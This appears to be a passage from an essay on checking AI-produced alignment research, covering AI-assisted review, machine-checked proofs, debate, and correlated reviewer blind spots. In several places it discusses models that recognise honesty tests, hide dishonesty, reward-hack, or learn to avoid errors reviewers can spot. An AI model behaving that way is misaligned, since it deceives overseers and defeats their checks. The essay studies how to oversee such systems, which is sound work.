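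The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the article's claims) as the teams without AI. The difference in minor errors could easily be chance. Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less found fewer errors than those that used it more, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if people had relied on it too much, though this difference could also be chance. So the experiment shows that AI assistance can reduce error detection but doesn't establish why.

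These teams worked between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Agents have since become much better at reproducing results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents 39 tasks that required reproducing results from published code. The best agent completed all of them, and the next four each completed 38.

Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment in which five of them tried to reproduce results from 20 articles. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long as working with an agent based on GPT-5.4. The real difference may be larger, because five of the 25 unassisted attempts hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. Once started, the agent needed no human help in 19 of its 25 sessions.

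This experiment measured speed. It had no independent answers to check the reproductions against, and finding coding errors wasn't part of the task. Rerunning the code can confirm that it produces the published number, but faulty code will produce the same wrong number every time. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether newer models would help people find more major errors or still lead them to find fewer.

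Both effects matter for the twenty reviewers in the earlier example, who caught 6.4% of all serious flaws by reading 80 of 500 results a week at random. If a tool made them 2.11 times as fast, they could read about 169 results. But if their detection rate fell in the same proportion as the number of major errors found in the 2024 experiment, from 40% to about 17%, they would catch

$$\frac{169}{500} \times 0.174 \approx 0.059$$

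or 5.9% of the flaws. The faster reviewers would do slightly worse. It would be unfair to predict the performance of current tools by combining a speed-up from 2026 with a loss from 2024, but a laboratory that measured only speed would miss the problem.

Nadgir and colleagues found that, with the five GPT models they tested, reviewers couldn't reliably save time by reading only the reruns that an agent was unsure about. The agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance. Failed commands lowered their confidence but had no bearing on whether the final answer was correct.

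### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a person's or an agent's confidence in a proof by using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. In Lean, a widely used one, an author or agent defines the objects involved and states the theorem in a formal language. A small core program then checks that the proof reaches the theorem by steps that Lean's rules allow, and rejects it if any step fails, regardless of its length or author.

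People still have to check that the definitions and the theorem mean what the author intended, and that the proof doesn't assume something it shouldn't. Problems can be hard to spot. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a formal theorem about a ratio may include cases in which the ratio is undefined in ordinary mathematics. But reading a theorem and its definitions usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

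The claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows why the exact statement matters. The question is whether a smooth fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, about ten thousand OpenAI agents produced a proof in 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17.

Proving any one of four statements solves the official Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D, in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Most people who mention the problem mean the version without a force, which the proof doesn't address. The fluid in OpenAI's example starts at rest, so it would stay at rest without the force. Lean can confirm a proof about the forced equations, but a person has to notice that the equations include a force.

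Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, subject to further scrutiny. Lean had checked only the formal version, so it could not have revealed the mismatch with the written paper that Hansen's team later found.

A correct proof may also teach people very little. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford describes how hard it has been for people to gain any understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Alignment researchers given a proof like this might be able to rely on its conclusion without knowing how to adapt the proof when the next system broke one of its assumptions.

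People did more of the checking for a result about the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic announced in August 2026. The hypothesis is that certain points of a function, its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, a staff member with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the whole hypothesis. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty other agents, and raised the proven share to more than 66%, but did not prove the hypothesis itself.

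Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for particular gaps, and the team then had Lean check a formal version. Later, an independent proof reached the same bounds by a different method. This adds evidence that Lean can't provide, because the second proof is unlikely to rest on the same misunderstanding of what the theorem should say.

Misstated theorems may become less of a problem as proofs become easier to produce. One reader of the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) commented that it would then be easier to revise a statement and try again.

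In alignment research, machine-checked proof best suits mathematical theory and some of the software around a model. For example, a laboratory might want to prove that an agent can't read files outside its own folder. If the formal definition of "read" covered opening a file directly but not following a link to it, the proof could be valid and the agent could still read the file. Engineers can at least discuss what that definition should include, but scheming has no agreed formal definition, so Lean can't yet help anyone prove that a model isn't scheming.

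### Debating one question, or dividing it up

Debate and task decomposition are meant for questions that nobody can state formally. For example, if a new training method raises a model's score on an honesty test from 70% to 90%, reviewers may want to know whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to recognise honesty tests.

A debate between two AI systems, with a person as the judge, might go like this:

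1. The first debater argues that the model has become more honest. It points out that the test questions were new, the gain was much larger than chance, and the model showed no sign of recognising the test.
2. The second attacks only the last claim. It quotes 40 transcripts in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested.
3. The first replies that the score is still 88% without those transcripts.
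4. The second answers that a model can recognise a test without writing this down. On a version of the test disguised as ordinary office work, the score rose by only three points.
5. The judge now has a narrower question to settle, which is whether the disguised version is a fair test of honesty.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judges between them, which can spare the judge from reading thousands of transcripts. The method relies on the hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, since a debater with a false answer has to defend every claim it makes, while its opponent needs to refute only one. It fails if neither debater notices the flaw, or if the argument ends at a point the judge can't settle. For example, deciding whether a test disguised as ordinary use is fair may take as much skill as the original question did.

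Task decomposition would divide the same question among several people or agents. One checks whether any test questions appeared in the training data, and another whether the gain could be chance. A third looks for signs that the model recognises tests. A fourth considers whether honesty in short answers carries over to work lasting several days. The first two tasks are fairly crisp, while the fourth is fuzzy and may be hard to supervise. If the conclusion needs all four answers to be right, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are is

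$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

Someone also has to choose the smaller questions. If nobody asks whether the training has taught the model to hide dishonesty better, a reviewer could get four correct answers and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Researchers have tested debate by asking judges questions about stories they weren't allowed to read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had human debaters who knew the story argue for different answers and show the judge short quotations from it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

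Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help. Much of that 28-point improvement could come simply from hearing evidence about the story. The ten-point difference in the earlier experiment is smaller but is better evidence for debate itself, because the judges in both groups had help from someone who had read the story.

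Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to split computer programs into parts that people could more easily check and repair. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), they report that non-experts with this help solved a third more problems and worked 3.3 times as fast.

These are substantial improvements, but all three experiments had answers that the researchers could look up or test. In the debate experiments, the judge's main disadvantage was not having read the story. Alignment experts can often read everything an agent produced and still not know what it implies about the next system. More recent work on *training* models through debate may not fill this gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, used another model as the judge, so its results can't show how much debate helps people.

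### All of the tools on one alignment result

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model less sycophantic, as agents did in the August study. An AI reviewer could search the code for benchmark questions that had leaked into the training data. A second agent could rerun the training with different random starting points and check whether the improvement held. A proof assistant could confirm that the scoring program calculates the geometric mean correctly, although ordinary software tests would probably be enough.

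A debate might help an expert decide whether the benchmark measures sycophancy or only a tendency to agree in very short conversations. None of the tools could show how a far more capable model would behave after the same training. Debate comes closest because it can at least bring out the assumptions behind each answer, but there is no known correct answer to check the judge's choice against.

The tools therefore help most with checking clear-cut results, somewhat with choosing measures, and very little with the final safety judgement. They could still free a lot of expert time for the harder work, as long as the experts know how often the tools miss something.

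### Testing the tools on known errors

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark from 78 of their papers to measure how many of the best human criticisms an AI reviewer also raises. When limited to five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 raised 27% of these human criticisms and Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39%. But a tool gets no credit on this benchmark for finding a serious flaw that every human reviewer missed, and a small group of experts most needs help with flaws of that kind.

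A team could instead collect finished projects with known errors, add some sound projects, and randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the tool. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar by including articles in which they had already found coding errors. The team should measure how many errors the reviewer and the tool find together, because a tool that finds half the errors alone could still make its user less careful. The team needs the sound projects to count false alarms, since a tool could find every error by flagging everything.

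Such a test needs a fair number of reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

chances to find an error. If the tool raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%, that is about 94 per group. With one error in each project and five hours for each review, the test would take 940 hours, or more than two weeks of the twenty reviewers' checking time. Putting five errors in each project would cut this to about 190 hours, though the team would need somewhat more because a reviewer who finds one error may be more likely to find the others.

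The answer key needs checking too. When Nadgir and colleagues examined agents' work on an earlier version of their benchmark, they found 15 tasks with mistakes and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Many of these problems were hard to notice until agents became good enough to run into them.

The team would also have to keep replacing the test. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that fixed tests can overstate the reliability of AI reviewers once authors learn to adapt to them. Research agents could adapt in the same way if developers train them on a tool's approval. Tests built from planted errors are also limited to mistakes that somebody thought to plant. Mistakes discovered after a result passed review, or after a company published it, make a harder test. The sign error behind OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts would be a good one to include, as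 long as the tool had not seen the correction.

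## How shared blind spots limit extra reviewers

A team can't tell how well its reviewers work as a group from their individual detection rates alone. Two people who each find 40% of serious errors will together find 64% if they miss errors independently, but only 40% if they miss the same ones. If reviewers' misses are correlated enough, ten experts will find few more errors than three.

### Averaging the scores of similar experts

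Suppose several reviewers each score how strongly a result supports a safety claim, and the laboratory averages their scores. Each score is the correct score plus an error. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of each reviewer's error (its average squared size) and $r$ the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The correlation is 0 when the reviewers' errors are unrelated and 1 when they all make the same error every time.

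The average of $n$ scores has an error variance that combines $n$ individual variances with $n(n-1)$ terms for the pairs of reviewers:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The average of $m$ fully independent scores has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers, which is how many independent reviewers would be as informative as the panel:

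$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, three reviewers count as 1.9 independent reviewers, and ten count as 2.7. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so it can never exceed about 3.3, however many reviewers are added.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this kind of limit for a decision-maker who combines several estimates. They called the upper bounds "remarkably low". A later paper on the same problem, *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile because each new one adds so little.

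Extra reviewers can only reduce error so far because part of each reviewer's error is shared by all of them. For example, they may all trust the same flawed benchmark, while only one of them misreads a table. Averaging their scores reduces the individual errors but not the shared ones. If each reviewer is typically wrong by two points on a ten-point scale and their errors have a correlation of $r = 0.3$, the typical error of the average is about 1.5 points with three reviewers, 1.2 with ten, and 1.1 with a thousand.

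Now replace one of the three with an equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to those of the other two. The new group has an effective size of

$$\frac{3^2}{3 + 2 \times 0.3} = 2.5$$

which is nearly as good as ten similar experts. The outsider doesn't even have to be as accurate. If the outsider's typical error were half as large again as the others', the mixed group would do about as well as the original three.

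These figures assume that the laboratory gives every score equal weight. The formula for $m$ also assumes that reviewers are equally accurate, though it still works with the average correlation if some pairs are more correlated than others. It leaves out any constant error that all reviewers share. If every reviewer scores every result two points too high, the average will also be two points too high, even if $r$ is zero.

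### Flaws that nobody from one background can see

Reviewers who are looking for flaws don't need to average anything, because one person's discovery can be enough to stop a bad result. Suppose a share $s$ of serious flaws is invisible to everyone from one background, and each reviewer from that background finds each of the other flaws with probability $d$. A flaw gets past $n$ such reviewers if it is invisible or if all of them overlook it, so the share they miss is

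$$s + (1-s)(1-d)^n$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, one reviewer misses 60% of the flaws, three miss 30%, and ten miss about 20%. After that, extra reviewers from the same background catch almost no additional flaws.

If an outsider who finds half of *all* flaws replaces one of the three, the group misses half of the flaws that are invisible to the other two, and one in eight of the rest:

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5^3 = 0.2$$

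The three reviewers now miss 20% of flaws, the same share as ten similar reviewers. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of being an outsider, because this outsider is also a better reviewer, finding 50% of all flaws while each insider finds 40%. But a weaker outsider would also help. The two insiders together miss 40% of flaws, so adding an outsider who finds more than a quarter of all flaws brings the share missed below 30%.

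The model assumes that reviewers find the visible flaws independently of one another and that some flaws are completely invisible. If each insider had even a 5% chance of noticing an invisible flaw, ten insiders would miss about 12% of all flaws instead of 20%. The model also leaves out false alarms, which an outsider unfamiliar with the field might raise more often.

The most doubtful assumption is that the group accepts whatever the outsider finds. Some blind spots disappear once somebody points them out, like a missing word in a sentence. Others come from a belief that the insiders hold firmly, and they may think the outsider is confused. If all the invisible flaws come from such beliefs and the insiders reject every objection, the group misses 30% again.

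Training for approval could also increase $s$. In the earlier example of an agent that learned to avoid most of the errors reviewers could recognise, the invisible share rose from 20% to 83%.

### What Condorcet's theorem assumes

A much older argument favours large groups. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved his jury theorem. It applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, the votes are independent, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, about 92% in a group of 11, and almost always in a group of 101.

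Without independence, the conclusion can fail completely. If everyone always votes the same way, a group of any size is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent because the voters haven't influenced one another. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. A hot or noisy room can also affect everyone's judgement.

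People's errors may well be independent once we hold their shared evidence and methods fixed, so the theorem could still apply within each set of circumstances. But in some circumstances the evidence or methods are misleading, and most people are more likely to be wrong than right. Adding people then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe a jury whose evidence includes an innocent person's hair that the wind blew to the crime scene. Adding jurors makes the group better at interpreting the evidence but can't improve the evidence itself. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

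Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each juror reads it correctly 70% of the time. Allowing for jurors who misread misleading evidence and end up right by accident, the chances of a correct verdict are:

| Number of jurors | Independent votes on the truth | Votes on shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% |
| 11 | 92% | 84% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

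The first column assumes that each juror is right about the truth itself 70% of the time. In the second, even a unanimous verdict from an enormous jury has a 10% chance of being wrong. Dietrich and List point out that if "beyond reasonable doubt" requires more certainty than the evidence can give, no number of jurors can meet that standard.

This is a reason for a laboratory to ask some experts to collect new evidence instead of asking all of them to read the same report. Ten doctors who each run a separate test on a patient can learn more than ten doctors who read one test result. But if all ten tests react to the same harmless substance, their errors are correlated, like those of the ten reassuring papers that assumed one theory.

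### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that separating the teams would make their errors independent, in which case two versions would hardly ever fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Every program passed 200 random test cases before the experiment began.

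Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of another, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the cases. Given how often each program failed, there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

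Students at different universities still made the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and all the common faults examined involved programs from both universities. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. From one of the points, the angle between the other two is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

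Experience did not prevent shared faults either. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

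The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment measured a casual classroom process, with a short specification and too little testing, and that a rigorous process could make similar errors rare. In their own experiment, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. The teams removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

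Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, and the published papers from the UCLA experiment reported no test of whether failures coincided more often than by chance. The UCLA specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. A separate NASA-led study, whose research group included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

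The reply also contains evidence in favour of using several versions. In the original experiment, a single program failed on about 700 cases per million on average, while three programs voting together failed on about 40, a reduction by a factor of about 18. But the groups of three would have failed on only about one case per million if the programs had failed independently. Anyone who assumed independence would have been right to add versions but would have greatly overestimated how reliable the groups were.

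Independence is even harder to establish when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. A laboratory that wanted a very small chance of calling a dangerous system safe would have the same difficulty, and it would have far fewer systems to test.

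The people in the experiment wrote small programs, which is a different task from reviewing research. But alignment researchers might also make the same mistakes as each other if they all find the same parts of an argument difficult. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have renewed interest in the technique by making extra versions easy to produce. A laboratory could have several agents separately write the code for an experiment, but it would still have to check how often they fail together.

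### Why low overlap can be misleading

Human reviewers of the same paper often notice different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, two reviewers shared only about a quarter of their points, which suggests that a second human reviewer adds a good deal.

Low overlap doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, because nobody's review mentions the flaws that everyone missed. Suppose a collection of papers contains 100 flaws, and two reviewers fit the model with $s = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$. Each finds 40 flaws, and they have 20 in common. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and an editor could do the same with flaws:

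$$\frac{40 \times 40}{20} = 80$$

The estimate is exactly right for the 80 flaws these reviewers can see, but it omits the 20 they can't. Adding reviewers from the same background would make the editor more confident in the wrong total.

Overlap is also an imperfect measure of how many *serious* flaws two reviewers both find. Some of the criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study were trivial or mistaken, and reviewers may leave out a problem because they have already mentioned a worse one. Editors often choose reviewers with different specialities, so a small group of alignment researchers who all work on the same methods might overlap much more in the flaws they find.

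### How large r might be among alignment researchers

The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and the case for extra reviewers changes a lot if the real correlation is much lower or higher:

| Correlation $r$ | Three reviewers count as | Ten count as | Thirty count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
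| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Research on other groups gives a rough idea of how correlated reviewers' errors might be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones, and estimated that panels of human annotators judging how sentences relate to each other were worth four to six. For panels of ten people, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the study treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so it would not have counted a mistake that most people made, and the true correlation could be higher.

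Experts' forecasts are a better comparison because researchers can check them against what happened. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) reports only modest dependence between how close different experts' central estimates came to the true values, and much less dependence in whether the true values fell within their 90% confidence ranges. Agreement among the experts did not predict how well their panel performed, so a laboratory shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as especially reliable.

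Neither comparison establishes the value of $r$ for alignment researchers. They work in a small field, read many of the same papers and often test the same few families of models, all of which could raise $r$ even without pressure to agree. But they openly disagree about basic questions, such as whether checking research is easier than producing it, which makes a correlation close to 1 unlikely on those questions.

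A laboratory could estimate a rough upper limit on $r$ from how much reviewers disagree when they score the same results separately. Their scores may agree because they share errors or because they are all responding to the truth, so the correlation between their scores must be at least $r$, provided their errors are unrelated to the true values. For example, if the scores had a correlation of 0.4, $r$ could be at most 0.4, and ten reviewers would count as at least 2.2 independent reviewers. The estimate would be uncertain if the reviewers scored only a few results.

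Measuring $r$ requires known answers. The finished projects that a team uses to test AI tools would also show which errors the same people tend to miss. But most of those answers would come from tasks with clear answers, such as finding a bug in the code. Reviewers could make nearly independent mistakes on such tasks and still share a strong bias about how a far more capable system will behave. The laboratory may not learn who was wrong about that until after it has released the system.

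## Diversity and groupthink in expert teams

A laboratory that can't measure how often its reviewers make the same mistakes can still pick people who seem likely to make different ones. But people differ in many ways, and each difference might help with different flaws. Suppose a panel is reviewing an agent's claim that the next model isn't scheming. In these invented examples, a new member notices something that the others missed:

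| How the new member differs | What the new member notices |
|---|---|
| Training | A statistician sees that the agent tried 40 analyses and reported one |
| Methods | Someone who studies models' internal workings doubts a conclusion that relies only on behaviour |
| Employer | Someone with no stake in the release asks why the team stopped testing early |
| Theory of the risk | Someone who expects abrupt changes questions an extrapolation from weaker models |
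| Demographic background | Someone who grew up speaking Hindi points out that every test was in English |

People often use evidence about one of these differences to argue for another. Grim, Singer and colleagues describe in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few* how a simulation of diverse problem-solvers was used to argue for a diversity requirement at UCLA and appeared in a brief to the US Supreme Court about the armed forces. But according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, the simulation was about how people represent and tackle problems, not necessarily about race, gender, age or life experience.

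Experts from different employers may still use the same methods. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at two universities made the same programming mistakes. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that studies of real groups have found both positive and negative effects of diversity.

### When a random group beats the best one

Hong and Page (2004) introduced the simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The problem-solvers are simple search programs. In the version that Grim and colleagues reproduced, 2,000 points form a ring, and each has a random value from 1 to 100. Each program consists of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A program with the numbers 3, 7 and 11 checks the point three steps ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same with seven steps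 and with eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three moves leads to a higher value.

Grim and colleagues compared a group of the nine programs with the best individual scores to a group of nine random ones. The programs in each group took turns, each starting where the previous one stopped. The best nine reached an average value of 92.5 and the random nine 94.8, and the random group did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs.

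The best programs lose because they are too similar. The mathematician Abigail Thompson describes one run with groups of ten and numbers up to 20 in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The ten best programs used ten different numbers between them, while one random group used 19, so it had more moves to try when it got stuck.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which assumes that no program finds the best point from every start, and that from any other point at least one program can find a better one. Thompson showed that the theorem needs a further assumption to be true, and argued that with this assumption it has little content. Her example has six different programs. If you pick 50 at random, allowing repeats, you will almost certainly get all six, and together they always find the best point. If you instead pick 10,000 and keep the best 50, you will almost certainly get 50 copies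 of the single best program, which do no better than one copy. The theorem therefore compares a full set of programs with one program, and a laboratory can't hire 50 copies of its best reviewer. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism with a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity, under assumptions it presents as fairer.

Thompson also doubted that diversity explained the simulation's results. When she made groups as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random group. Grim and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they measured diversity differently. Hong and Page's measure counts the programs (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same moves. Ten programs could therefore get the maximum diversity score while using only ten of the 20 available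 numbers, whereas ten random programs would use about 16 on average. Grim and colleagues avoided repeating numbers, so their diverse groups had more moves. Groups benefit from having more ways to make progress, and reviewers who disagree with each other don't necessarily add any.

The result also depends on the problem. On a completely random ring, a program's score barely predicts its score on another ring (the correlation is 0.16), so the "best" programs are mostly lucky. If neighbouring points have similar values, the correlation rises above 0.9, and past a certain smoothness the best nine narrowly beat the random nine. Giving the programs more numbers to choose from restores the random group's advantage, while smaller groups favour the best performers. In a variant where all nine programs search at once and then continue from the best point any of them has found, mixed groups do best,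 and the best mixture has about three or four top performers out of nine.

In all these simulations, everyone can see immediately whether a new point is higher. Reviewers have no such score on a fuzzy task, so they may reject an outsider's good objection. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose correct answers are hard to demonstrate. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability. The models still give a laboratory a reason to check whether its top candidates all use the same methods, but it can't use them to decide how many outsiders to hire.

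### Small groups chosen on their record

Research on forecasting gives better support for a small group of experts, because it uses real people's judgements. In January 2006, the *Wall Street Journal* named Sung Won Sohn the most accurate of about 50 economists over the previous six months. Over the next six months, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) use his case in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* to show how hard it is to pick a single best expert. They suggest ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the judgements of the top few.

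They tested this on 40 sets of experimental data, in which nearly 1,400 people estimated things like distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average person's. The small groups had two to ten members, and the figures are averages over those sizes.

| Method | Experiments, ranked on full record | Economists, ranked on latest forecast |
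|---|---|---|
| Best past performer | 25% | 15% |
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Average of a small group | 42% | 26% |

The small group's lead over the average of everyone was statistically significant for the economists but not for the experiments. It also depended on having a good record to rank people by. In the experiments, when Mannes and colleagues ranked people only on their most recent answer, no small group of any size beat the average of everyone. The version published in 2014 covers 90 data sets and recommends taking the top five.

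Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, tested several ways of choosing a small group from a larger panel on 30 sets of US and euro-zone forecasts. Groups chosen by ranking forecasters on their previous year's accuracy beat the whole panel in 87% of cases, with a squared error 16% lower on average. A better method started with everyone and repeatedly removed the person whose departure most improved the accuracy of the group's average forecast on past data. It beat the panel in 90% of cases, with a squared error 26% lower, and kept about ten people on average. This method can drop an accurate forecaster who only repeats what the others say and keep a less accurate one whose errors offset theirs, so it selects for diversity without anyone having to define it.

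These findings apply to averaging, but much of a reviewer's work is closer to solving a technical problem. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that, in earlier research, diversity mattered more for estimating a quantity and ability mattered more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. If that holds for alignment research, a laboratory should choose the most able people to check a proof or an experiment's code, and give more weight to diversity when it asks a panel for the probability that the next model is scheming. However, unlike economists, who find out every quarter how wrong they were, reviewers who judge future AI systems rarely get such feedback.

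### Groupthink and having the same training

A diverse panel is of little use if its members keep their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis described this problem in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), using cases such as the Kennedy administration's failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He defined groupthink as what happens when a close-knit group's desire for unanimity overrides its motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically. Members censor themselves, take silence for agreement, and pressure anyone who dissents.

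Shared training is a different problem, because it can lead people to the same mistake even when they aren't trying to please one another. Janis thought that similar backgrounds made groupthink more likely, but similar people who argue freely aren't engaged in it. People can also copy each other just because they lack information. Olsson and Loveday give the example of doctors who routinely removed children's tonsils until the 1960s, often unnecessarily, because other doctors did.

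A laboratory could partly tell these problems apart by collecting written verdicts before the panel meets. If three of six reviewers write down serious doubts that nobody mentions in the meeting, the meeting is suppressing them. If all six approve in private, they may be right or may share a blind spot, and running the meeting better won't reveal which.

Later research supports only parts of Janis's theory. In a 1977 experiment, Flowers found that teams proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts when the leader promoted a favourite solution early, but the team's cohesion made no clear difference. Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records Janis had not seen, and thought the presidents' political calculations explained them better than a desire for unanimity did. This evidence gives a laboratory more reason to stop its most senior expert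 from speaking first than to separate friends.

### Keeping independent views alive

The simplest precaution is to have people commit to a judgement before they see anyone else's. Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings, used to show them other people's forecasts first. *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (Olin Business School, 2019) describes research on 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings announcements, including experiments that randomised what users could see. Blind forecasts were collectively so much better that Estimize started hiding other forecasts until a user had posted their own. In the resulting paper, Da and Huang found that seeing other forecasts made each person more accurate but made the group's average less accurate, because people stopped using what only they knew. A reviewer who reads a colleague's verdict first may therefore write a better review but make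 the panel less accurate.

The effect isn't universal. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* describes a continuing debate in which some researchers expect seeing other people's answers to correct wild guesses. In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) compared people who worked separately with people who each built on the previous person's solution. They found that the better method depended on the problem's complexity and the people's skill. A laboratory could use both methods by asking reviewers for separate verdicts first and then letting them improve on each other's work.

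The way someone asks for a review can influence it. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes research in which 40% of participants seeking a second opinion on a building's height chose a question that included their own estimate. Three-quarters of those who wanted to look competent included it, compared with a quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the answer.

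The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps discussion but removes much of the social pressure. Experts answer anonymously, a coordinator sends back a summary of the answers and sometimes the reasons, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. But many of these studies gave students general-knowledge questions, which is very different from asking experts about an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

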